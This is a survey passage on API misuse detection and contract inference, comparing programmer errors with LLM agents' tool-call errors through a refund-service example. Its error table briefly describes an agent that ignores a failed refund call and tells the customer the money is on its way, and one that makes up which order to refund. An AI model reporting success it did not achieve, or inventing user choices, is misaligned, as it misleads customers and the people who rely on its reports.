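| Missing condition | Uses a value the current state does not allow | Refunds $60 when $15 is left | Precondition |
| Redundant call | Repeats a call that already worked | Refunds $15 twice on an order with $45 left | Precondition |
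| Missing error handling | Ignores or misreads a failed result | `issue_refund` fails, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way | No contract on the call |
| Rare in the human datasets | Invents a tool or an argument | Calls `refund_order`, or adds `"override": true` | Schema |
| Rare in the human datasets | Omits or mistypes an argument | Sends the amount as "all of it" | Schema |
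| Wrong operation (Li's "replaced") | Chooses the wrong tool | Issues a permitted refund when the customer wanted an exchange | No contract on the call |
| Logic error, not a misuse | Makes up a value the user never gave | The customer has two orders, and the agent picks one | No contract on the call |

Some of these entries depend on how the schema or precondition is written. The schema shown earlier for `issue_refund` would accept `"override": true`, because JSON Schema allows undeclared arguments unless the developer forbids them. A check on the remaining balance would allow both $15 refunds, so the precondition has to test whether the shop has already paid this claim.

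A contract on a tool call runs only when the agent makes the call, so it also cannot catch an email that the agent never sends. Pysklo and colleagues found that agents that did not attempt part of a task never recovered, whether or not they had documentation.

The made-up order number is probably the most worrying row in the table. If the customer owns both orders and both have enough left to refund, the call satisfies every condition the shop could reasonably write. Only the conversation shows that she never said which order she meant. Iyer found a related gap when he scripted 400 calls to one tool with arguments meant for another. In 61 of them the arguments fit the schema, so no schema check could have told those calls from correct ones.

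### Do models err as programmers do?

The categories of programmer misuse and agent misuse match only in part. All five kinds of programmer misuse in the table have agent versions, and so does MUC's small category for iteration. An example of the iteration problem is that Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop calls at a little over 70 when Patel and colleagues asked it to make many independent calls in one step. A programmer can also get a loop wrong, but a correct loop over 100 orders makes all 100 calls.

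Fabricated values have no close counterpart in human API misuse. In an ordinary program, a value that nobody supplied usually reaches the call as null, and if the code lacks a null check, it typically throws an exception that the programmer can see. An agent missing the same value may make up a plausible one, in which case the call goes through but tends to do the wrong thing.

The frequencies of different errors vary across the available studies, though nobody has measured them in a comparable way. Missing conditions are the most common error in MUBench, but missing calls outnumber them in Li's GitHub data. Hallucinations are the most common in Zhuo's completions, and wrong values are the most common in *Agent Seer*. Each ranking depends on which errors the study covered. Li and colleagues did not count wrong values of the right type, and Zhuo and colleagues could not observe missing checks.

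The studies also examine code at different stages. Human misuse datasets mostly leave out errors that a compiler or an early test catches, such as the method names that programmers presumably often mistype. Zhuo's completions had no such filter, whereas Lu and colleagues discarded programs that failed to compile, and the misuse that remained looked much more like human misuse.

A fair test would put programmers' and models' code through the same filter, for example by comparing first drafts from both. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to guess that models make the same kinds of errors as programmers in code that compiles, but that guess fits direct tool calls poorly. A tool call's schema works roughly like a compiler. Once it has rejected invented names and wrong types, the remaining errors are mostly skipped steps, values that are wrong for the current state, and values that are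 wrong only for the particular user. Research on programmers covers skipped steps and some kinds of missing check extensively, but includes very little on plausible values that the caller made up.

### When the caller chooses each call afresh

The other large difference is that an agent has no fixed calling code. It writes each call anew from the whole conversation, so its mistakes are better described by a rate than by a location in the code. The chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of calls. If an agent gets 1% of its calls wrong and the errors are independent, that chance is about 18% over 20 calls (1 − 0.99²⁰).

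Testing also proves less about an agent, because one that gets 3% of its refunds wrong would still pass 100 test refunds about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real conversations are more varied than tests, so the errors may cluster on requests that no tester thought of. The measured error rate applies only to one model with one set of tool descriptions, so a developer who changes either has to measure again.

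Changing a tool's description can help a great deal. Bandlamudi and colleagues added one sample input to the description of each tool in one of their applications, and the share of tests that Mistral-Large completed without error rose from 11% to 76%. Editing a description is the closest equivalent to fixing a bug in the calling code, because a single edit improves every later call. But it only makes mistakes less likely, and 10% of those tests still had an argument of the wrong type.

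An agent that chooses each call afresh can also respond to an error nobody planned for. Pysklo and colleagues had nine models write code that called copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and used another model to label what went wrong in 4,032 runs. With the relevant documentation in the prompt, the agents recovered in 54.8% of the runs where a command failed during execution. Looking up the correct value was among the strongest predictors of success, and simply repeating the failed call predicted failure.

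Recovery depends on the service reporting that something went wrong. In the same experiment, agents given documentation called the wrong operation in only 0.5% of runs, but none of those runs passed. Likewise, if the shop never checks the remaining balance on order A-1042, the service accepts the $60 refund and the agent gets no error message.

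## Rules mined from common usage

To check every refund, a shop needs a list of rules, and few APIs come with one. But the shop may already have dozens of programs that issue refunds. If nearly all of them call `verify_customer` first, that is some evidence that the API requires it. Since at least 2005, researchers have built tools that look for such patterns in code and report the places that don't follow them.

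A usage pattern is a way of using an API that occurs often in a body of code. This section covers static misuse detectors, which infer patterns from code and look for violations without running it. Other tools infer rules from program runs or documentation.

### How a detector works

Nielebock and colleagues divide the process into five steps:

1. Collect code that uses the API, from the project being checked or from other projects.
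2. Turn each usage into a simpler form that a program can compare with others.
3. Find the patterns, which are the forms that occur more often than some threshold.
4. Filter the patterns, for example by how often each one occurs.
5. Compare the project's code with the remaining patterns and report deviations as possible misuses.

Most detectors also rank their reports, because they can produce far too many to read. A detector named DMMC produced 1,945 reports on one version of Google's Closure compiler.

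Step 2 largely determines which rules a detector can learn. Amann and colleagues surveyed 12 detectors and tested four that work on Java:

| Detector | What it records about each usage | When it reports a deviation | What it ranks highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMMC | The set of methods that the code calls on one object | Few usages have the same set, and many have one more call | The most unusual sets |
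| Jadet | Pairs of calls, in order | The pattern occurs at least 20 times, and the deviation is at least ten times rarer | Rare deviations from common patterns |
| Tikanga | Statements about time, such as "`close()` follows `write()`" | The statements occur at least 20 times | Deviations from the strongest associations |
| GrouMiner | A graph of calls, branches and loops | At least 90% of similar usages have one more element | Rare deviations from common patterns |

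A set shows that the code calls both `hasNext()` and `next()`, but not which comes first. Ordered pairs add the order, and a graph can also show that an `if` statement controls a call or that one call uses the result of another.

### A worked example

Suppose a project has 85 methods that use Java's `Iterator`, and they fall into four groups:

```java
// 80 methods: check, then fetch
while (it.hasNext()) { process(it.next()); }

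// 3 methods: also remove some elements
while (it.hasNext()) { if (isOld(it.next())) it.remove(); }

// 1 method: fetch without checking
return orders.iterator().next();

// 1 method: check the list instead of the iterator
if (!orders.isEmpty()) { return orders.iterator().next(); }
```

DMMC reduces each method to the set of calls on the iterator. The first group becomes {`hasNext`, `next`}, the second becomes {`hasNext`, `next`, `remove`}, and the last two methods both become {`next`}. For each usage, DMMC then computes a "strangeness" score:

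strangeness = 1 − E / (E + A)

E is the number of usages with exactly the same set, counting the usage itself, and A is the number whose set has the same calls plus exactly one more. For {`next`}, E is 2 and A is 80, so the score is 1 − 2/82, or about 0.976. DMMC's threshold is 0.97, so it reports both methods for a missing call to `hasNext()`. The 80 ordinary loops score 0.04.

One of the two reports is right, because there may be no orders. The other is a false alarm, because that method has already checked that the list is not empty. DMMC gives both the same score because `isEmpty()` is called on the list, not on the iterator.

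Suppose a programmer adds a third method that calls `next()` without any check. The score for {`next`} falls to 1 − 3/83, or about 0.964, and DMMC reports none of the three methods, so adding a misuse leaves the project with no warnings.

### From frequent to correct

The case for this kind of detector rests on four assumptions:

1. Most uses of an API are correct.
2. A use that departs from the common pattern is a misuse.
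3. The detector has enough examples to find the pattern.
4. The form in which the detector records usages can express the constraint.

The assumption that most uses are correct holds up fairly well on average. In *Active Learning of Discriminative Subgraph Patterns for API Misuse Detection*, Kang and Lo (2022) drew 500 API uses at random from 16 open-source Java projects and had at least two people judge each one. They labelled 115 (23%) as misuses. The judges agreed only moderately before discussing their differences, so the figure is rough. It is still the closest estimate here of the share of API uses that are wrong, which the studies of bugs and apps did not measure. Kang and Lo chose APIs already known for misuse, so the share for a typical API is probably lower.

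Individual projects differ widely from the average. In Apache Jackrabbit, 5 of the 90 sampled uses were misuses, while in the database H2, 43 of 84 were. A detector trained only on H2 could easily learn a wrong pattern.

Nearly all uses of some APIs are wrong. Kang and Lo give the example of code that encrypts text with DES, an old and insecure method. So many programs do this that the secure alternatives can look like deviations. Copying code probably explains many of the mistakes in Android apps, and it makes the problem worse because a detector counts each copy as separate evidence.

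Code from language models also varies in quality from task to task. Lu and colleagues detected no misuse in GPT-5.5's programs for digital signatures or random numbers, but a good deal in those for storing keys and setting up secure connections. The most frequent pattern may therefore be a good guide to one API and a bad guide to another, and readers can't tell which from the counts alone.

### Three experiments on MUBench

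Amann and colleagues ran the four detectors through three experiments based on their MUBench dataset.

**Experiment P** measured precision. Each detector mined patterns from a project and then checked the same project. Two researchers reviewed the detector's 20 highest-ranked reports. The experiment used five projects: two on which the detectors reported a lot, two on which they reported very little, and one chosen at random from the rest.

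Experiment RUB (for "recall upper bound") tested what the detectors could find with ideal examples. For each of 64 known misuses, the researchers cut the corrected code down to the relevant lines and gave the detectors 50 copies along with the faulty file. If a detector still missed the misuse, the cause was the detector itself, not a shortage of examples.

**Experiment R** measured recall without this help. The detectors had to find 53 misuses in real projects, learning only from each project's own code. 39 of the misuses came from MUBench, and the detectors had found the other 14 in Experiment P.

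| Detector | Precision in the top 20 (P) | Recall with correct examples supplied (RUB) | Recall without them (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jadet | 4 of 39 (10.3%) | 15 of 64 (23.4%) | 3 of 53 (5.7%) |
| GrouMiner | 0 of 66 (0%) | 31 of 64 (48.4%) | 0 of 53 (0%) |
| DMMC | 8 of 81 (9.9%) | 15 of 64 (23.4%) | 11 of 53 (20.8%) |
| Tikanga | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 13 of 64 (20.3%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

In total, the researchers confirmed 17 of 230 reports, or about 7%. The samples are too small to determine which of the three better detectors is the most precise. The reviewers were also lenient, accepting a report that a call to `hasNext()` was missing even if it left out that the program had to act on the result.

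Most of these tools were already known to have low precision. In their original evaluations, GrouMiner, Jadet and Tikanga had scored between 5% and 10%. DMMC had scored 74%, but on only 19 reports from one project. Nobody had measured recall before. Even the low recall figures from Experiment R are inflated, because 14 of its 53 misuses were ones the detectors had already found. The four detectors together found only 2 of the other 39, which came from MUBench. DMMC reported both, but ranked them 309th and 613th, where a developer is unlikely to look.

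The detectors also found only one kind of mistake in Experiment P. The 17 confirmed reports covered 14 distinct misuses, and in each the code took an element from a collection or iterator without first checking that an element was available.

The researchers left out 26 of the 55 project versions in MUBench because they could not compile them. The remaining versions may not be typical, but that seems unlikely to explain such poor results.

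### Why detectors report correct code

Amann and colleagues looked for the cause of each of the 213 false alarms in Experiment P:

| Cause | False alarms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon but correct use | 73 | Code reads the key of a map entry and has no need for the value. Most code reads both, so the detector reports that `getValue()` is missing. |
| Imprecise analysis | 51 | A helper method makes the required call, but the detector does not look inside it. |
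| Correct alternative | 41 | Code checks `isEmpty()` on a list instead of `hasNext()` on its iterator. |
| Use inside a class | 26 | A class in Closure joins two iterators into one. Its `next()` method takes an element from the second iterator without checking it, because callers must already have called the class's own `hasNext()`. |
| Dependent objects | 14 | Two lists always have the same length, so the code checks the size of only one. |
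| Bug in the detector | 5 | DMMC reports a violation but lists no missing call. |
| No fixed number of calls | 3 | Code adds text to a string once, but the pattern does so twice. |

Better engineering could remove some of these false alarms. Amann and colleagues estimate that following calls into other methods would eliminate 14 of the 51 due to imprecise analysis. Most of the 26 in the "inside a class" row also come from looking at one method at a time, since they involve an object that several methods of the class share. Only four involved a class calling its own API. The researchers thought a warning might even be justified for the dependent objects, because a later change to one of the lists could break the code.

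The uncommon uses and the correct alternatives are a more basic problem, and they account for just over half of the false alarms (114 of 213). The detector usually analyzed this code correctly and flagged a use that was in fact unusual, but the use was not a misuse. The assumption that a deviation is a misuse is therefore the weakest of the four.

The refund service could easily produce the same error. Suppose nearly all of the shop's programs call `verify_customer` before `issue_refund`, because they handle refunds that customers have written in to request. The shop then recalls a faulty kettle, and a new program refunds everyone who bought one. There is no requester to verify, but a detector would report every refund in the new program as a violation. If the shop had used the mined rule to block calls, it would have delayed refunds to thousands of customers.

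### Why detectors miss misuses

GrouMiner found nearly half of the misuses in Experiment RUB and none in Experiment R. The two experiments used somewhat different sets of misuses, but Amann and colleagues think the main reason is that most projects contain too few correct examples of the API in question. A detector that requires a pattern to occur 20 times cannot learn it from a project that uses the API five times. Lowering the threshold would let the detector learn from fewer examples, but it would also mistake more coincidences for rules.

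Even with 50 perfect examples, all four detectors missed misuses that their published designs should have let them find. In 22 of these 48 failures, the detector had not recorded the relevant detail. For example, a program that decrypts a message must pass the constant `DECRYPT` when it sets up the cipher. None of the four detectors records the arguments of a call, so they cannot detect a wrong constant. In another 15 failures, the detector could not match the faulty code to the right pattern. For instance, a program that makes two calls in the wrong order shares no ordered pair of calls with the correct version, so Jadet treats the two as unrelated.

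Most detectors also cannot find redundant calls. They look for code that lacks part of a pattern, and code with an extra call still contains the whole pattern. Of the 12 surveyed detectors, only DroidAssist might find redundant calls, because it estimates how probable a sequence of calls is, but its developers never published an evaluation.

In the refund service, every surveyed detector can in principle find a refund that lacks the call to `verify_customer`. But a detector that ignores arguments can't distinguish a $60 refund from a $15 one, so it can't learn from any number of examples that the amount must not exceed what is left on the order.

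### MUDetect

*Investigating Next Steps in Static API-Misuse Detection* (Amann, Nguyen et al., 2019) introduced MUDetect, a detector that addresses these problems one by one.

MUDetect represents each method as a graph with a node for every call and every piece of data. Eight kinds of edges connect the nodes and show, for example, which object a call acts on, which call comes first, which condition controls a call and which code handles an exception. To find patterns, it starts from single calls and extends each pattern one node at a time, as long as the larger pattern still occurs at least 10 times.

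It also has several filters against false alarms:

- It ignores methods whose names start with `get`, unless the code uses the result. This should stop it from demanding that code read both the key and the value of a map entry.
- It drops a report if the code fully matches another pattern. If checking `isEmpty()` is common enough to be a pattern of its own, that code no longer counts as a deviation.
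- It ignores objects that a class stores in its fields, and calls that a class makes to its own methods.

To rank the reports, the researchers tried 34 formulas on known misuses. The best one combines how common the pattern is, how rare the deviation is, and how much the code and the pattern overlap. It put 19 known misuses in the top 20 reports for their projects. Ranking by pattern frequency alone put 14 there, and ranking by overlap alone put 1.

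The researchers tested MUDetect on a larger version of MUBench. They added 107 misuses from a study that had checked running programs against specifications, keeping only cases where the project's maintainers had accepted a fix. They also measured precision on ten projects instead of five. MUDetect's precision was 21.9%, while the four older detectors scored between 2.6% and 8.8%. It found 72.5% of the misuses when the researchers supplied correct examples, but only 20.9% when it learned from the project itself.

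A second version, MUDetectXP, learns from other people's projects on GitHub. It counts how many projects contain a pattern instead of how many times the pattern occurs, so unusual code in one project cannot create a rule by itself. This raised recall to 42.2% and precision to 33.0%. (There are 31 correct reports out of 91 according to the paper's text but 30 according to its table, so some later papers give the precision as 34.1%.) The researchers supplied examples only for APIs with known misuses, and they acknowledge that this may have made precision higher than it would be in practice.

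The gains show that a shortage of examples was a large part of the problem. When MUDetect learned from the project itself, it had a median of 105 examples for APIs whose misuses it found and 11 for APIs whose misuses it missed. But some APIs have little or no other code to learn from. For 5 of the 59 APIs in the test, the researchers found no project on GitHub that used them, and for another 13 they found fewer than 50. A shop's internal refund service would have no outside users.

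MUDetect's false alarms also had different causes. None came from an alternative that was itself a known pattern, and only one came from an object stored in a field. Of the 114 false alarms, 84 (74%) were uncommon but correct uses, compared with 34% for the older detectors. Better engineering removed many of the errors in reading code, and most of the remaining false alarms came from treating rare code as wrong.

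MUDetect still can't check values. Fifteen of the misuses it missed even with ideal examples involved an illegal argument. It also replaces every comparison with the same symbol to match equivalent conditions written in different forms. It could therefore learn that a program should compare the refund with the remaining balance, but it couldn't detect a reversed comparison.

Some of the findings were still useful to developers. MUDetect and MUDetectXP found 27 misuses that nobody had reported before. The researchers proposed fixes for 16 of them in eight pull requests, and maintainers had accepted three by publication. One of these fixed a crash in Closure.

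### Adding examples and human judgement

If a detector reports correct code because it has never seen anything similar, one remedy is to show it more varieties of correct code. Lamothe, Li and Shang (2021), in *Assisting Example-based API Misuse Detection via Complementary Artificial Examples*, generated them automatically. They first ran MUDetect on 818 projects, which gave 206,302 reports, and reviewed a random sample of 384:

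| Judgement | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real misuse | 13 |
| Correct alternative | 108 |
| Correct use for a different purpose | 155 |
| Not sure | 108 |

Only 3% of the reports were clearly right, and the share would be 32% even if every unsure case were a misuse. Lamothe and colleagues sampled from all reports and not just the top 20, so the comparison with the 21.9% above is not a fair one, but it does show how much a developer depends on the ranking.

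The researchers then wrote five rules for rewriting correct code without changing what it does. One rule swaps the two branches of an `if` statement and reverses its condition, and another turns one kind of loop into another. They applied the rules to known correct examples, gave MUDetect both the original and rewritten versions, and ran it on 50 new projects. This removed 55 reports, all of them false alarms, and MUDetect still found the same 90 of 95 known misuses in a separate test. But MUDetect had originally made 7,327 reports, so more than 99% remained. Rewriting an example produces another way of doing the same thing, but the largest group in the sample was code that used the API for a different purpose.

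The source of the examples matters as well as their number. Nielebock and colleagues proposed searching for similar code each time a programmer changes a method, and found that a project's own code and outside code helped with different misuses. A comparison of two versions of MUDetect also suggests that the source matters. MUDetectXP missed 17 misuses that the single-project version had found, and 10 of them involved an API defined in the project itself. Outside code may not use such an API the way the project does.

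Kang and Lo's detector, ALP, instead learns from examples that a person has labelled as correct uses or misuses. It collects about 2,300 uses of an API from GitHub and selects around 50 for labelling, favouring those representative of many others. It then looks for parts of the graph that occur more often in correct uses than in misuses, or the reverse. It gives no verdict on code unlike anything in its training data, whereas the older detectors would report a misuse.

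On MUBench, ALP had a precision of 43.9% and a recall of 56.3%, both higher than MUDetectXP's. Of the 500 random uses, 23% were misuses, so picking uses at random would give a precision of about 23%. MUDetectXP's precision on them was 27.6%, barely better than chance, and ALP's was 44.7%. This test counted every report instead of only the top 20, so MUDetectXP got no benefit from its ranking. Still, the result suggests that a few dozen human judgements can be more useful than hundreds of unlabelled examples. Those judgements have to come from someone who knows how the API must be used, and that person could perhaps write some of the rules directly.

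### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still relies on the idea that frequent code is correct. *AFGNN* (Pirapuraj, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to turn each API usage into a list of numbers, so that similar usages get similar numbers. The detector then groups the usages into clusters, treating those in large clusters as correct and those in small clusters as possible misuses.

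AFGNN has a reported precision of 52.2% and recall of 86.2% on MUBench. Its F1 score, which combines the two, is 65.0%, the highest in the paper's comparison. However, the test set contains 162 misuses and 162 correct uses, so a program that flagged every usage as a misuse would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 66.7%, slightly above AFGNN's. AFGNN's figures imply that it also flagged about four out of five correct uses. With a stricter setting, it classified 58.4% of the examples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

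The same paper lists other researchers' results on MUBench. The most precise detector, by Can Li and colleagues (2024), combines rules from code, documentation and the library itself, and has a precision of 72.2% and a recall of 43.0%. These numbers are hard to compare with AFGNN's or with those from Experiments P and R, since misuses usually make up far less than half of the usages in a real project.

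Pirapuraj and colleagues tested whether a small language model, GraphCodeBERT, could produce the clusters. Its best F1 score was 50.6%. They left out large models because those are costly to run and hard to train further for the task.

The results for large models come from other datasets. LLMAPIDet, which prompts ChatGPT with rules derived from earlier misuses, found 48 of 291 misuses of deep-learning libraries, a recall of 16.5%. *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* (2025) repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini and got 17.8%. Both models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to what a current model could find.

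Large models have done much better on cryptography, where the rules are well known. *Beyond Rules* compares a GPT model with CryptoGuard, a tool that checks fixed rules. On one benchmark, GPT missed 3 misuses and CryptoGuard missed 24. On another, GPT missed none and CryptoGuard missed 40, but GPT raised many false alarms.

A language model can suggest a rule without counting examples in a project, which could help with APIs that few programs use. But its suggestions need checking too. *Generating API Parameter Security Rules with LLM for API Misuse Detection* (2024) warns that rules taken directly from a model can be incorrect or too general, and that incorrect ones can lead a detector to report bugs that don't exist.

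## Contracts inferred from executions and documentation

Code that calls `issue_refund` usually doesn't show the refund amount, because it is known only when the program runs. A record of the run contains the amount. Since at least 1999, researchers have used such records to infer contracts. Others have inferred them from documentation, which may include rules that no run reveals.

### Conditions from observed values

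The most widely used tool for this is Daikon. It works in four steps, as Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, explain:

1. Daikon adds recording code to a program. A developer then runs the program, for example on its tests, to record the values of its variables at the start and end of each operation.
2. Daikon builds candidate conditions by filling variables into 75 templates, such as "x is never zero", "x is at most y" and "y = ax + b".
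3. It discards every candidate that is false in even one run.
4. It reports the rest as "likely invariants". A survivor at the start of an operation is a likely precondition, and a survivor at the end is a likely postcondition.

Suppose the shop records five runs of `issue_refund`:

| Run | Paid | Balance left before | Amount refunded | Balance left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $80 | $80 | $0 |
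| 2 | $60 | $15 | $15 | $0 |
| 3 | $120 | $120 | $40 | $80 |
| 4 | $35 | $25 | $20 | $5 |
| 5 | $250 | $250 | $95 | $155 |

The steps above would treat seven possible candidates as follows:

| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| The amount equals what the customer paid | Run 2 rules it out |
| The amount equals the balance before | Run 3 rules it out |
| The balance after is zero | Run 3 rules it out |
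| The amount is above zero | Survives |
| The amount is at most the balance before | Survives |
| The amount is below $100 | Survives |
| The balance after is the balance before minus the amount | Survives |

The $100 limit is a false precondition. The shop has no such rule. These five customers just happened to be owed $100 or less. If the shop put the limit in a gate, the gate would block the refund for a $140 coat.

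The real Daikon estimates how likely each condition would be to hold by chance, and reports the condition only if that probability is below a threshold the user sets. With only five runs, it may not report several of these candidates, including the correct ones. But this filter guards only against coincidence. If the shop sold nothing for more than $100 last year, 5,000 runs from that year would support the false limit even more strongly than five.

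A bad run can also remove a true condition. If the log included the $60 refund on order A-1042, which had $15 left, Daikon would discard the rule that a refund can't exceed the balance, because that run broke it. Past runs are therefore a less reliable source of contracts for a service whose callers already make mistakes.

Ernst and colleagues give an example of a false survivor from a small Java stack class. Daikon reported that the stack never contains null, but only because the tests never put null on it. They still consider the report valuable because it reveals a gap in the tests. A tester who reads "the amount is below $100" would likewise know to try a larger amount, but a gate that enforced this condition would block valid calls with larger amounts.

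### Rules about order

Daikon would also miss the rule that `verify_customer` comes first, unless the shop recorded the verification as a value at each refund. *Perracotta* (2006), by Yang, Evans and colleagues, infers rules about the order of calls instead. It checks every pair of calls in a trace to find pairs that alternate, such as taking a lock and releasing it.

Most earlier tools required a rule to hold throughout the trace, so one buggy run could hide it. Perracotta tolerates some violations. Take a log with V for a verification and R for a refund:

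V R V R V R R V R

Perracotta splits the log into pieces, each with one or more Vs followed by one or more Rs. Here the pieces are VR, VR, VRR and VR. Three of the four have exactly one of each, so the pair's satisfaction rate is 75%. In their larger experiments, the researchers kept pairs with a rate of at least 90%. A log in which 39 of 40 pieces had exactly one of each would pass, at 97.5%.

Alternation is stricter than the rule the shop needs, though. A customer who returns two items may need only one verification, and another may verify her account to change her address. Both cases lower the rate without breaking any rule. The researchers had seven looser templates for pairs of calls but used only alternation in this study because it had been the most useful in practice.

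Their largest test was on the Windows kernel. They recorded 5.8 million calls while running ordinary programs such as Windows Media Player, and Perracotta inferred 7,611 rules. Two filters reduced these to 142:

- The first removed pairs in which the first function itself leads to a call to the second, since a programmer who calls the first can't forget the second.
- The second kept pairs with similar names, such as `ExAcquireFastMutex` and `ExReleaseFastMutex`.

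The researchers read all 142 rules and judged 56 of them (40%) useful. They gave ten rules to a program that checks code against them, which led them to a bug that could freeze the file system in Windows Vista. Microsoft's developers confirmed and fixed it. Analyzing the checker's results took about a day of work per rule.

The name filter works well for locks and files, where programmers give the two operations similar names. `verify_customer` and `issue_refund` have no word in common, so the filter would remove the shop's most important rule about the order of calls.

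Perracotta also found 4 of the 16 rules that Microsoft's checker for device drivers enforced at the time. It missed 5 because its templates could not express them, and 7 because the recorded runs never made the relevant calls. More runs might have let it find those 7.

### Conditions from documentation

Documentation can contain a rule that no caller has ever followed. Java programmers often write it in a semi-structured form called Javadoc, with tags for arguments, results and exceptions. A comment for the refund service might be:

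```java
/**
 * @param amount  the sum to refund, must be positive
 * @throws IllegalArgumentException if amount is greater than the balance left
 */
void issueRefund(Order order, double amount)
```

*Automatic generation of oracles for exceptional behaviors* (Goffi, Gorla and colleagues, 2016) describes Toradocu, a tool that turns comments about exceptions into checks. From the last tag above, such a tool could derive a test that the call throws an `IllegalArgumentException` if the amount is greater than the balance.

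The researchers used these checks to improve tests that other programs generate. A test generator can easily produce a call that refunds $60 when $15 is left, but it can't determine what should happen next. According to *TOGA* (2021), generators instead treat crashes and undesirable exceptions as signs of a bug. The generator might therefore report a bug if the refund service correctly rejected the call, and would report nothing if the service wrongly paid out $60. Toradocu's checks made tests from the generator EvoSuite 8% more effective at finding faults and reduced its false alarms by 33%. Tests from another generator, Randoop, became 16% more effective.

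Toradocu's checks test the operation, not its caller. In Meyer's terms, the contract of an operation with a documented exception allows the bad call and specifies the response. But the same comment also shows which calls to avoid because, as Marcilio and Furia point out, knowing when a method throws an exception to signal a bad call amounts to knowing its precondition. The shop could therefore use the derived condition to check calls before they reach `issue_refund`, as well as to check how `issue_refund` responds.

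Jdoctor, the successor to Toradocu, also translates comments about arguments and results. *Translating Code Comments to Procedure Specifications* (2018) reports a precision of 91%. This figure measures the translation of the comments, not whether the comments were correct. Marcilio and Furia note that documentation can be inconsistent with the code or incomplete, and Jdoctor would have nothing to translate if the `@throws` line above were missing.

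### How researchers judged inferred rules

*Automated API Property Inference Techniques* (2013), by Robillard, Bodden and colleagues, surveys over 60 methods from papers published between 2000 and 2010. It distinguishes usage patterns from rules, which a developer or analyst asserts are required. Methods that count which calls occur together in source code infer unordered patterns, and Perracotta infers sequential ones. Contracts belong to a third group, behavioral specifications, which also describe what a program does when a caller breaks the rule.

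Daikon falls outside the survey because it also infers conditions on a program's internal variables. Toradocu came too late to be included, but an earlier tool, Doc2Spec, also inferred rules from Javadoc. Its rules had a precision and recall of about 80%, yet when its developers used them to look for bugs, roughly 74% of the bug reports were false alarms. This is probably because tested code seldom breaks correct rules but may constantly break wrong ones.

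Most researchers judged their results by reading them, and often read only a few. For one tool, researchers discussed 4 of the 1,100 inferred models. Robillard and colleagues single out the Perracotta study as thorough because its researchers read everything that remained after filtering, but those researchers still relied on their own opinion of what was useful. Only one of the sequential methods had a user study.

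The results for contracts looked better. One tool produced correct, directly usable conditions in 76% to 98% of cases. However, the test covered 13 small classes, and the researchers had written eight of them.

Some of the difficulty in validating inferred specifications is unavoidable. Researchers infer specifications because hardly anyone writes them down, so they usually have no official list to check their results against. Gabel and Su, two of the researchers in the survey, wrote that this makes validation "difficult and subjective".

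### Conditions proposed by language models

Daikon can report only conditions that its templates can express. In October 2026, Michael Ernst, who helped develop Daikon, and two colleagues replaced the templates with a language model. Their tool, Oca, prompts the model for up to five conditions that should hold at the start of each operation and up to five that should hold at the end. It inserts them into the program as checks, runs the existing tests and discards every condition that fails, much as Daikon does.

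*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) compared Oca and Daikon on open-source Java projects, using GPT-4.1 mini as the model. On average, 28% of Oca's surviving conditions called one of the project's own methods, which Daikon's templates do not allow. In the shop, such a condition might be `amount <= order.balanceLeft()`.

This freedom creates a new danger, because checking a condition means running it. If a model proposed a condition that calls `issue_refund`, checking it would send money. When a test that used to pass begins to fail, Oca searches for the condition responsible and disables it, but it can't detect a side effect that doesn't make a test fail. The shop would need to run Oca on a copy of the service that has no access to real payments.

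Two reviewers measured false positives by judging 50 conditions from each tool, without knowing which tool had produced them. They asked whether each condition followed from the code and the programmer's evident intent, or held only because the tests were too narrow. They rejected 38 of Daikon's conditions (76%) and 9 of Oca's (18%).

Earlier results for Daikon were far better. *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) found that Daikon recovered the known conditions in a set of small programs. The 2007 paper on Daikon reports that a verifier could prove over 95% of the conditions Daikon inferred for some Java programs. The new comparison used large, active projects, whose tests probably cover less of what callers might do.

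Arvan and colleagues also tested whether the conditions could reveal 25 real bugs. For each bug, they:

1. ran both tools on the faulty program, leaving out the tests that expose the bug;
2. ran the tests they had left out, to see whether any inferred condition failed;
3. checked that the same condition always held in the corrected program.

Oca exposed 9 of the bugs and Daikon 4. Five of Oca's nine came from one project, Apache Commons Collections. Of the 20 bugs from other projects, Oca exposed 4 and Daikon 3, so the bug counts are weaker evidence for Oca than the difference in false positives.

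The researchers also varied the information they gave the model. It produced the most surviving conditions when it was given the operation's code and a description of the surrounding class. When they added examples of observed inputs and results, the model sometimes based conditions on the numeric range of those values. If the shop showed a model its five refunds, the model might well propose the $100 limit too.

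### Contracts derived from the code

Another approach is to calculate the contract from the code. Weakest-precondition analysis works backward from the end of an operation, line by line, to find exactly when the operation will fail and what it changes if it succeeds. Its main weakness is loops, because for each loop somebody has to supply a condition that stays true on every pass.

*Hybrid Mechanical and Agentic Specification Inference* (Grieskamp, Zhang and Kashyap, 2026) uses an AI agent to infer specifications for programs in Move, a language for blockchain smart contracts. The agent can call a mechanical analysis as a tool, fill in the missing loop conditions and run a verifier to check the result.

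The researchers tried this on 26 pieces of code. They counted a contract as complete only if it also detected every deliberately altered version of the code in a set withheld from the agent. Without the analysis, the agent completed 99% of its runs with the stronger of two models and 93% with the weaker one. Adding the analysis left these rates about the same but reduced the cost by 11% to 21%. It cut the cost by 40% to 64% on code without loops but raised it by an average of 9% to 22% on code with loops.

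These contracts are much more reliable than Daikon's as descriptions of the code, because a verifier has checked them for all inputs. Whether they contain the rule the shop needs depends on how the programmer wrote the service. One of the paper's examples moves an amount from one balance to another:

```
Balance[from].v -= amount;
Balance[to].v += amount;
```

The analysis correctly derives that the operation fails if the first balance is smaller than the amount. It can do so because Move stops a program whose subtraction would go below zero. Now suppose the refund service adds to a running total instead:

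```java
payments.send(order.customer(), amount);
order.refunded += amount;
```

Nothing here fails when the refund amount is too large. A correct analysis would find that each refund adds its amount to the refunded total, with no upper limit. The resulting contract would accurately describe the service but would allow it to refund $105 on a $60 order.

### Combining the sources

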